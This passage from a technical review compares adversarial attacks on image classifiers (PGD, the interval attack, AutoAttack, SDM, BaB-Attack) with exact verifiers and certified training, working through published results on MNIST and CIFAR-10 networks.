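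Mądry and colleagues are not entirely consistent in their wording. At one point they describe first-order adversaries as attacks that rely only on first-order information, a description that could include the interval attack. But when they state their conjecture, they mention only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, and in their introduction they describe PGD as the strongest attack using "the local first order information about the network".

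The word "local" matches its usual meaning in optimisation theory, where the order of a method depends on the information it receives. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) defines a first-order oracle as a source that takes a point and returns the function's value and gradient there. An algorithm may query the oracle at any number of points and do any amount of calculation between queries, but it gets information about the function only from the oracle.

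By this definition the interval attack is not first-order. To compute the interval gradient, an attacker needs the range of every hidden unit, which it gets from the weights. Backpropagation also uses the weights, but the ordinary gradient depends only on the function being computed, so two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient wherever it exists. Their interval gradients can differ. For example, ReLU(x) has an interval gradient of 1/2 on [−1, 1]. Applying the ReLU a second time leaves the function unchanged, because its output is never negative. But the bounds on the first ReLU are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, with a combined range of −0.5 to 1, so the second multiplies the slope by 2/3 and the interval gradient falls to 1/3. An oracle would give identical answers for both networks, so no algorithm that relied only on those answers could produce 1/2 for one and 1/3 for the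 other.

An attacker restricted to ordinary gradients could try to approximate the interval gradient by averaging gradients at random points in the region. This would succeed in the worked example, where the average equals the interval gradient, but it generally fails with hundreds of pixels. For example, a first-layer unit might have 784 weights of equal size and be switched on only in the top quarter of its range. Its values at random points cluster so tightly around the middle of the range that the threshold for switching on is about 24 standard deviations above the average. The unit would practically never be on at a sampled point, so sampling would give it a weight of zero, while the interval gradient gives it a weight of 1/4. Wang and colleagues similarly say that an earlier attack may miss violations because it estimated the surroundings of an input by sampling.

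*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes a similar dispute in optimisation theory. Interior-point methods came to outperform algorithms that earlier theorists had proved optimal. The proofs were correct, but they covered only methods that treat the function as a black box and query it point by point. Interior-point methods use the problem's internal structure, so the limit did not apply to them.

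A theorem in Chewi's lectures shows how severe such limits can be. It concerns functions on a d-dimensional cube whose value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. To get within τ of the minimum for every such function, a deterministic algorithm that can only query values needs at least ⌊L/(2τ)⌋ᵈ queries. With 784 pixels and L/(2τ) = 2, that is 2⁷⁸⁴ queries. Similar results hold for maximisation and for algorithms that also receive gradients. The bound is for the hardest function in a very broad class, so a particular trained network may be easier to attack. Still, the theorem shows why an attacker would want more than values and gradients at individual points. Reading the weights removes this limit, although finding the exact worst case remains NP-hard.

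So the interval attack weakens the practical argument built on the conjecture, though it doesn't refute the conjecture in its narrow form. A white-box attacker has the weights by assumption and can use them to compute bounds. The final stage of the attack also counts against a stronger reading of the restart experiment. On the two MNIST images, PGD climbed to the much higher losses using only gradients once it had a suitable starting point, which 100,000 random starts had failed to provide.

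## Stronger attacks tried on the same trained networks

Wang and colleagues drew two images at random from those on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. This guaranteed some gap between the attacks, but not its size. PGD's 100,000 runs on each image ended with losses between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ended in a similarly narrow range. The interval attack's chance of succeeding from a random start was above one half. PGD's failures are consistent with a chance of at most about 3 in 100,000, so the interval attack was at least 16,000 times as likely to succeed. Two images can show that PGD sometimes misses what a better search finds, but not how often.

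### The interval attack on three networks

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues attacked 1,024 randomly chosen MNIST test images on three networks, all products of PGD training at ε = 0.3. The first has two hidden layers of 512 units, and the second has five of 2,048. The third is the convolutional network that MadryLab published for its MNIST challenge. The last three columns give the share of images on which each attack succeeded:

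| Network | Accuracy without attack | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 98.1% | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers | 98.8% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional | 98.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that the interval attack finds 47% more adversarial examples than PGD on average. They average relative gains of 43%, 38% and 61%, but the 38% is a mistake. It is the gain over Carlini and Wagner's attack on that network, while the gain over PGD is 29% (from 34.4% to 44.4%). Correcting this lowers the average only slightly, to just under 45%.

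How hard each rival attack searched matters more. On the first two networks, every attack had equal time, about 54 seconds on the smaller and 467 on the larger. Wang and colleagues don't say how they divided PGD's iterations among restarts. In runs of 40 steps, the usual setting in these experiments, PGD could have made 180 restarts on the smaller network and 1,050 on the larger, and a lead of 17 or 10 points over so many restarts would be a strong result. One long run would be a much weaker baseline, because PGD with a fixed step size can end up repeating the same loop.

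They don't claim that the attacks had equal time on the convolutional network, and its row in the table probably compares quite different amounts of effort. MadryLab's public leaderboard lists the interval attack at 88.42% accuracy, an error of 11.6%, which matches the table. It lists a single run of PGD at 92.52%, an error of 7.5%, close to the table's 7.2%. So the 61% gain seems to compare a leaderboard submission with one PGD run. With 50 restarts, PGD lowers the accuracy to 89.62%. The interval attack's accuracy is 1.2 points lower than that, which means 12% more errors.

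Wang and colleagues tried training a small MNIST network against the interval attack, which can find failures that PGD misses. Training with PGD soon reached 89.3% accuracy under attack. Training with the interval attack took about 15.5 hours to reach 80%, 47 times as long as PGD training, which therefore needed roughly 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues expect the gap to widen on larger networks and recommend training on sound bounds instead. They don't report whether the network trained with the interval attack resisted that attack any better.

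### Four years of attacks on one network

The leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison than most papers do because the network and the perturbation set stayed the same from 2017 until the contest closed in 2022. Contestants submitted altered copies of the 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and MadryLab counted how many its network still classified correctly. Each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

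| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, one start | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 50 starts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on the best-chosen wrong class | 88.85% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally adversarial attack | 88.79% |
| January 2019 | Interval attack | 88.59% |
| February 2019 | Interval attack, second entry | 88.42% |
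| February 2019 | Distributionally adversarial attack, adaptive version | 88.06% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| February 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | 88.13% |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

(MadryLab dates the adaptive version to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist, so its place in the order is approximate.)

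Running PGD from 50 starts instead of one lowered the accuracy by 2.9 points. The new attacks of the next four years together lowered it by another 1.62 points. The best entry made the network fail on 1,200 images and PGD with 50 starts made it fail on 1,038, so PGD missed at least 162 images that have adversarial examples. It may have missed more, since the best entry may not have broken every image that PGD broke.

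Those 162 images show that 50 restarts aren't enough, but they don't show that PGD could never have reached them. On a similar network, Mosbach and colleagues reached 88.0% using PGD with 10,000 starts. The leaderboard has no PGD entry with that many starts, and its rules limit how much an attack can change the images but not how much computing time it can use. Part of the lead of some later entries may therefore come from a longer search.

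Progress had also nearly stopped. In the two and a half years after the adaptive attack of early 2019, submissions improved the record by six images. The leaderboard doesn't show whether few failures remained to be found or the later attacks all missed the same ones.

### Changing the objective, the start or the search

PGD starts at a random point and follows the gradient to increase the cross-entropy loss. The other attacks on the leaderboard each change one or more of these three choices.

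MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues, changes the objective. It makes a separate run for each wrong class (nine on MNIST) to increase that class's score minus the correct class's score. In a linear classifier each of these differences is linear, so if an allowed perturbation can raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's, the run for that class succeeds from every starting point.

Output-diversified starts keep the attack's objective unchanged but choose starting images that spread out the network's outputs before the ascent begins. Fifty random images from the ball may look different to a person but produce nearly the same outputs, so the attack gets far fewer than 50 distinct attempts. On the leaderboard, PGD with these starts beat the interval attack by 0.29 points, and it needs only ordinary gradients, not bounds.

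The distributionally adversarial attack changes the direction of each step. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, observed that PGD treats every image on its own, and they let the images in a batch influence each other. Image i moves along the sign of

∇ᵢL + (c/M) · Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∇ⱼL + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

Here ∇ᵢL is the ordinary gradient for image i, M is the number of images in the batch, and c sets how much they influence each other. The similarity K equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The first term in the sum adds the gradients of similar images, and the second pushes similar images apart, so they spread into regions where real digits are rare. The scale of K adapts to the batch. With 200 images, a pair at the median distance has a similarity of only 0.005, while a pair at half that distance has 0.27. In practice, only near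 neighbours influence an image. If c is 0, or the batch has only one image, the method reduces to PGD.

A single run of this attack reduced accuracy on MadryLab's network to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for PGD. When both attacks used 200 steps and 50 starts, the figures were 88.79% and 89.49%. Restarts closed most of the gap, as they did for the interval attack. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, Zheng and colleagues' attack still lowered accuracy by 2.8 points more than PGD after ten starts. On CIFAR-10, their attack left 44.98% accuracy and PGD left 45.09%. They suspect that photographs are too varied for a batch to represent the data well.

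That last result is a reason for caution about the whole leaderboard. MNIST has received far more of this kind of testing than any harder dataset. A trick that gains a point on MNIST may gain only a tenth of a point on photographs, and Wang and colleagues tested the interval attack only on MNIST.

Zheng and colleagues believed theirs was the only first-order attack that really outperformed PGD, and thought further progress might require higher derivatives. Later leaderboard entries did better without them. The Square Attack uses no derivatives at all. It picks a randomly placed square patch, moves all the pixels in it to the edge of their allowed range, and keeps the change if the network's outputs move towards a mistake. The patches shrink as the search goes on. On the leaderboard, it beat PGD with 50 starts by 1.37 points.

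The Square Attack result bears on Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which covers attackers who can use only the loss and its gradient at points they choose. The Square Attack is within that class because it needs only the loss, while the interval attack is outside it because it reads the network's weights. But the conjecture holds only that no attacker in the class does significantly better than PGD, and whether 137 images in 10,000 is significant depends on what the network is for.

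### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

By 2020, researchers could choose from many attacks, most of which had settings to tune, and those testing a new defence had little reason to tune them well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, aimed to remove these choices. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function, and replaced both.

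Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for a pixel. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one, which helps the search get past small dips in the loss. With ε = 8/255, the steps can shrink from 16/255 to about 0.06/255. The user chooses only the number of steps, and a longer run spends more of them exploring.

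The second problem is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks when a network is very confident. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2. The wrong classes then have a combined probability of about 1.8%, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to that probability. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its decisions stay the same, but the probability of the wrong classes falls to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network on which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

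Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), doesn't depend on the scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 6 and 2 the result is −4/8 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplication by 100. It turns positive when a wrong class takes the lead. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the numerator alone, so it would go from −4 to −400.

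Croce and Hein compared these changes on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best all-round version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while changing the step size lowered it by less than two.

AutoAttack runs two forms of APGD and two older attacks:

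| Part | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | the highest loss | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with a targeted DLR loss | a point where a given wrong class wins | nine runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class | nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | a higher loss, without gradients | one run of 5,000 queries |

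An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it. The parts run in order, and each attacks only the images that survived the earlier parts, so a fragile network takes far less time to test than a robust one. The nine targeted runs follow the same reasoning as MultiTargeted. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the wrong classes on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes in total.

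The Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients, so it provides a check when misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail. This check is probably the most useful feature of the combination, because three gradient attacks that agree may all be wrong for the same reason.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack, and they ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) write in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that AutoAttack was still the usual test for image classifiers in September 2026. They could not use the standard version because their network starts from a random internal state and gives slightly different outputs each time, so they used a variant that averages the gradient over 20 runs.

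### Attacks since AutoAttack

Most attacks published in 2026 beat AutoAttack by little, when they beat it at all. One of the more interesting comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, who argue that PGD often succeeds at raising the loss and still fails to change the label. In their example, two altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image fall in the range of losses where the label could go either way:

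| | Loss | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.196 | 30.25% | 20.24% | still correct |
| Second version | 1.057 | 34.74% | 57.45% | wrong |

The first version has the higher loss because its correct class has the lower probability. But the rest of the probability is spread over many wrong classes, so none of them is more probable than the correct class. An attack that selects only for high loss will therefore choose the first version, even though it doesn't cause a misclassification.

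Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then pushes down the lower-ranked classes one after another so that the probability they lose can go to the strongest wrong class. Each stage starts where the last one stopped, and the cycle can repeat after five stages. On one adversarially trained network, Liu and colleagues found 190 images on which PGD failed but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, and SDM failed on 20 of them.

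On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, SDM succeeded on 4.2 percentage points more images than APGD alone. Over eight combinations of dataset and training method, it succeeded on 0.25 points fewer images than the whole of AutoAttack, but used only 15–20% of the computation. When Liu and colleagues replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, the new combination succeeded on only 0.41 points more images than the original, apparently because AutoAttack's targeted runs already succeeded on most of the images that SDM does. The better reason to use SDM is its speed. On a large ImageNet network, AutoAttack took 112 hours on one graphics processor and succeeded on 70.52% of the images, while SDM took about three hours and succeeded on 70.31%.

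Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built rival combinations by a different route. Their attacks look for the smallest change that makes the network fail, so a single run gives the accuracy at every ε. A program assembled the combinations step by step, each time adding the attack, or the extra steps, that gained the most per query on 17 networks. Scionis and colleagues then compared the results with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, with up to 12,000 queries per image:

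| Limit on the change | Average advantage over AutoAttack | Networks where at least equal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞) | −0.2 points | 5 of 13 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 0.6 points | 10 of 13 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 1.5 points | 13 of 13 |

For ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger, although it used at most about 6,700 queries per image on average. It fell furthest behind under the Euclidean limit, on an ImageNet network whose accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Scionis and colleagues think that ℓ∞ attacks are close to saturation because researchers have concentrated on them for so long. If they are right, AutoAttack's figures are more reliable for ℓ∞ than for other perturbation sets.

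Even for ℓ∞, the gap on a single network can be larger than these averages. On RobustBench's second-ranked model, another attack lowers accuracy to 2.2 points below AutoAttack's figure. A defence ranked this high may be unusual in ways that help it resist a fixed set of attacks.

Many evaluations don't use the full set of attacks in AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and reduces the runs from 100 steps to 40 to save time. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, so shortening AutoAttack this way changes a score by about as much as SDM does.

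### Failures that every attack misses

A network's score under one attack is a poor guide to how much a stronger attack will lower it. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. One network still classified 60.1% of the images correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while another lost only 2 percentage points. Across the 42 networks, the share of images still classified correctly after 10 steps had almost no correlation with the further drop at 200 steps (−0.006).

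The same short test also gave a better predictor of how much accuracy a network would lose to more steps. Huang and colleagues measured how much further ten steps reduced the correct class's lead than a single step did, relative to the drop that the gradient at the original image predicts. Networks with a large value had curved loss surfaces on which more steps kept strengthening the attack, and the value's correlation with the later loss of accuracy was 0.81. The short test took about 2 hours of computing and the full one 41, so an evaluator could use this measure to choose which networks to test fully. However, these were ordinary pretrained networks that had not been adversarially trained. Adversarially trained networks usually lose much less accuracy to extra steps. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost 4.2 points between 7 and 20 steps.

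Another approach is to judge an attack against the best result anyone has obtained. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same network, keeps the best result at each perturbation size, and scores every attack by how close it comes to those results. Scionis and colleagues use the same measure, and on their 13 test networks their ℓ∞ combinations average 99.57% of the best. But the score is relative to what the attacks in the pool found, so if they all miss an adversarial example, the image counts as robust and no score drops. Scionis and colleagues list as a limitation that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks.

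Could the overlap between attacks reveal how many failures remain? Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The figures from Liu and colleagues allow the same calculation for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. Per 10,000 images, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on 5,471, PGD alone on 184, and the other attack alone on 157. If the two attacks missed images independently, the number missed by both would be about

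184 × 157 / 5,471 ≈ 5

AutoAttack with SDM inside it succeeded on 5,902 images of the same network, at least 90 more than the two separate attacks combined. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of at least 17. The estimate's assumption is wrong because both attacks follow gradients through the same network, so an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The 90 is only a minimum, and using these attacks to estimate how many images AutoAttack and SDM missed would run into the same problem.

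## What exact solvers and guaranteed bounds reveal

If the network is small enough, a complete verifier can show how many vulnerable images every attack misses, which the overlap between attacks can't. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists. Running it on the whole test set gives the true robust accuracy. Subtracting that from the accuracy under PGD gives the exact share of images for which an adversarial example exists but PGD didn't find one.

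### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

A network of weighted sums and ReLUs consists of linear pieces. Within one piece, every unit stays on or stays off, so each output is a linear function of the pixels. Standard software can quickly find the worst input in a piece by solving a linear program, but the number of pieces makes the full search difficult. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) let a solver choose the piece. They give each unit that could be on or off a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program.

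Let z be the input to a unit, y its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on z over the perturbation set. The equation y = max(z, 0) then becomes

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, y must equal 0, and y ≥ z then rules out any positive z. If a is 1, y must equal z, and y ≥ 0 rules out any negative z. These conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly, whereas the parallel lines of symbolic intervals only enclose it. A unit needs its own variable only if it is unstable, meaning that l is negative and u is positive.

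A final condition requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. If the solver finds values that meet every condition, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is safe.

The function from the interval attack's worked example shows how the solver avoids trying every combination:

g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) + 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 1

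The attacker wants g to be positive for some x between −1 and 1, and PGD succeeded from only a quarter of the starting points. Suppose the solver first considers the case where the second unit is off. The first unit's output is at most 1, so g is at most −0.5, and the solver can discard this case without deciding whether the first unit is on. If the second unit is on, x is at least 0.5, which forces the first unit off. Then g = 4x − 3, so the solver finds the maximum, g = 1 at x = 1, without needing a starting point.

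This procedure is called branch and bound. To bound a group of cases, the solver lets the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1. This allows everything the real network can do and more, so the bound is sound. The method is practical only if the solver can discard nearly all cases in large groups.

Tight bounds l and u greatly speed up verification. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic first and use slower linear programs only for units that might still be unstable. On one MNIST network, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. This rose to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the perturbation set, and to about 4,600 seconds when they replaced each pair l and u with a symmetric range around zero.

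The training method also affects how long exact solving takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 units, at ε = 0.1. The network trained on sound bounds had an average of 121 unstable units per image, and the solver settled more than 95% of its images without splitting on any unit. The adversarially trained network had 546 unstable units, and the solver took 136 seconds per image, about 39 times as long as for the first network.

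### What PGD missed on exactly solved networks

For five combinations of network and ε, Tjeng and colleagues settled all 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Training | ε | Errors without attack | Errors under PGD | True worst-case errors | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Sound bounds | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Sound bounds | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
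| Sound bounds | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Sound bounds | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column excludes images the network misclassifies without any attack. On the adversarially trained network, PGD missed 71 images, about one in eight of those an attacker could break. At ε = 0.4 it missed 976.

The larger gap is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the network it was measured on was never trained against an attack. The only direct comparison is at ε = 0.1, where PGD missed a similar share of the vulnerable images on networks with and without adversarial training, though the networks also differed in design. PGD seems to have been run from a single random start per image, so restarts would probably have narrowed each gap.

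Exact solutions also show which kinds of images PGD misses. For each vulnerable image, Tjeng and colleagues computed the minimum distortion, the size of the smallest perturbation that produces an adversarial example. Against four networks trained on sound bounds, PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε, the largest perturbation allowed.

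Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only from starting points that lead to an adversarial example. If the attacker may make changes of up to 0.1 and changes of 0.03 are enough, adversarial examples probably fill a sizeable part of the ball and many paths lead to them. If the image needs changes of 0.099, they occupy only a small region at the edge. At the same minimum distortion, PGD also did better on networks trained and tested with a smaller ε.

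If PGD missed only images of this kind, its error would be fairly mild, since the accuracy measured at ε would be correct for a slightly smaller ε. But Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

Given up to 20 minutes per image, the exact solver could only narrow the worst-case error rate of the adversarially trained network with 546 unstable units to between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD had found an error rate of 4.10%.

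### Searching over activation patterns

For images in the undecided range, no attack has succeeded and no verifier has proved the image safe. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack for these images. It searches over the on/off settings of the network's units, called activation patterns, instead of over pixel values.

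The attack uses a verifier that can compute, for any partial activation pattern, a sound lower bound on the correct class's lead over one chosen wrong class. If the bound is positive, no input with that pattern is misclassified as the chosen class, so the search drops all inputs with that pattern.

Verifiers usually split the group with the worst bound first, because they have to deal with every group eventually. The resulting search tree is wide and shallow. An attacker needs only one complete pattern that contains an adversarial example, so BaB-Attack uses beam search to go deep quickly. It fixes eight units at a time, which splits each group into 256, and computes all their bounds in parallel on a graphics processor. It then randomly draws a limited number of groups to continue with, weighting each by e^(−0.1 × bound). A group with a bound of −20 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be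 drawn as one with a bound of −10. Once a group looks promising, a mixed-integer solver searches it with many of the variables already fixed.

BaB-Attack also makes use of failed gradient attacks. PGD with output-diversified starts supplies a pool of near misses, inputs for which the correct class only just wins. The pool serves two purposes:

- In diving, the attack finds the units that have the same setting in every near miss and fixes them at that setting. The remaining problem is much smaller, but this step can exclude real adversarial examples.
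- In local search, the attack starts from one near miss, frees the units on which the near misses disagree, and keeps the rest fixed. A solver then looks for the best input under those restrictions, and the result goes back into the pool.

Zhang and colleagues first ran strong attacks, AutoAttack and two forms of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, on all 10,000 test images for each network. They passed the images that withstood every attack to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and called an image a hard case if the verifier could not prove the network robust on it. They then ran BaB-Attack on each hard case for up to an hour.

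| Network | Proved safe | Hard cases | Broken by BaB-Attack | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 27 |
| MNIST, B | 6,746 | 616 | 32 | 584 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 148 |
| CIFAR-10, D | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 264 |
| CIFAR-10, E | 4,435 | 914 | 6 | 908 |
| CIFAR-10, F | 900 | 1,207 | 26 | 1,181 |

The main text describes these six networks as adversarially trained, but according to the appendix, F had ordinary training. F's 26 broken cases are therefore better evidence about the attacks than about adversarial training.

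Running the usual attacks with more restarts broke few of the hard cases. The Square Attack, with 20 restarts, broke four on network A and three on B. FAB broke none on any of the six networks, even with 50 restarts. A general-purpose mixed-integer solver matched BaB-Attack's 20 on network A, but on B it broke only 20 and averaged 2,210 seconds per success, compared with 167 for BaB-Attack.

Most of the gain on network B came from local search. Beam search alone broke six hard cases, and adding local search raised this to 31. This means many of the missing adversarial examples had activation patterns close to those of inputs that gradient attacks had already found. Zhang and colleagues had also tried restarting PGD from the near misses, but this didn't help, so PGD had apparently come close to these adversarial examples but could not reach them.

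These figures bound the error of the three strong attacks. On network A, the attacks overstated robust accuracy by at least 0.20 points, because BaB-Attack broke 20 more images, and by at most 0.47 points, because the verifier had proved all the other surviving images safe. The ranges are wider for network B (0.32 to 6.16 points) and network E (0.06 to 9.14 points).

The success rate on hard cases is a poor guide to the rest, because the cases solved within an hour were presumably easier. The rate also varied widely between networks, from 43% on A to 5% on B and under 1% on E. BaB-Attack's failure on an image does not prove that the image is safe, because diving discards possibilities without checking them.

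An image can also remain undecided for reasons unrelated to robustness. Tjeng and colleagues took a network whose worst-case error rate they could place only between 14.36% and 30.81%, and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. This made the network much easier to analyse, with no sign that it had become more robust. The upper limit fell to 18.26%, while the error rate they could demonstrate rose slightly, to 15.03%.

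Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units. The network's true robust accuracy can't change, but proofs become harder to find.

### Networks with planted adversarial examples

Tjeng and colleagues warned about networks with adversarial examples just inside the limit, and researchers have since built such networks deliberately as tests. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to have adversarial examples that are known to the researchers but missed by strong attacks. They did this to test verifiers, because any verifier that declares an image with a known adversarial example safe must contain a mistake. The networks are just as informative about attacks, because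 they show that strong attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist.

The data are artificial. Each input is a random point with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and a random label, 0 or 1. Each network has 20 of these points, and Zhou and colleagues choose 10 of them and plant an adversarial example for each. They make it by moving every coordinate of the original point up or down at random by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts it close to a corner of the ball.

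Training then pursues two conflicting goals. One part of the loss makes the network misclassify each planted point. The other is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, using PGD with up to 150 steps and 150 restarts, so that the network gives the correct answer wherever the attack looks. Two adjustments make this possible:

- The first part of the loss stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would spread to neighbouring points and give the attack something to follow.
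- Each training step reuses the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data. With only the newest ones, the network kept becoming vulnerable again to perturbations it had already learned to resist.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Both attacks missed 206 of the 260 examples planted in 26 networks. On two networks, they also measured the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point. It was 0.00026 where ε was 0.5 and 0.00073 where ε was 0.2.

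These networks are counterexamples to the claim that an input must be safe if PGD with 1,000 restarts and AutoAttack both fail on it. They don't show that ordinary adversarial training produces such cases. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the newest perturbations, as ordinary adversarial training does, none of the planted examples stayed hidden in the four settings they tried. Hiding them required an objective designed for that purpose and a long record of past attacks. The inputs were also tiny and randomly labeled, so there was no real pattern to learn.

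### Training on sound bounds

Wang and colleagues' answer to the failures that the interval attack found was to train on sound bounds. The cheapest bounds come from interval bound propagation, which according to Melis and colleagues is at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. In each layer it tracks a centre μ and a radius r for every unit:

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

W holds the layer's weights, b holds its constants, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Suppose a unit computes 3p − 2q, where p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1. The centre is 0.7 and the radius is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the unit's input lies between 0.2 and 1.2 and it is always on. If each value can change by up to 0.2, the radius doubles to 1.0 and the unit becomes unstable. A ReLU is applied to both ends of the range.

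The final layer gives a lower bound on the correct class's score minus each wrong class's score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) treats these bounds as the method's output. Training computes the loss as if all these differences were at their lower bounds at once, then changes the weights to reduce that loss. This takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary pass and doesn't require an attack.

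Loose bounds can still be used for training because the network adapts to them. According to De Palma, the loosest bounds have proved the best for training, because they change more smoothly and continuously as the weights change. However, training with them lowers accuracy. The radius grows with the absolute size of the weights, and positive and negative weights can't cancel. Training therefore has to keep the weights small to keep the radius small, which probably limits how finely the network can distinguish images.

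Most methods therefore compromise between bounds and accuracy. *MixTrain* computes bounds for only a random sample of the training images and adjusts the balance between accuracy and provable robustness as training proceeds. The newer methods that De Palma builds on combine bounds with an attack. One of them, CC-IBP, takes a weighted average of the correct class's lead under PGD and the lower bound on that lead. If the lead under PGD is 3 and the bound is −5, with a weight of 0.1 on the bound, training uses 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. Another, SABR, computes bounds only over a small box around the point the attack found.

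Neither of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantee comes from running a branch-and-bound verifier on the trained network, and training on bounds only makes that verification more likely to succeed.

De Palma adds a second network, an adversarially trained "teacher", and trains the certified network to imitate its internal features. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, a new record for certified training of ReLU networks. The harder settings show what the guarantee costs:

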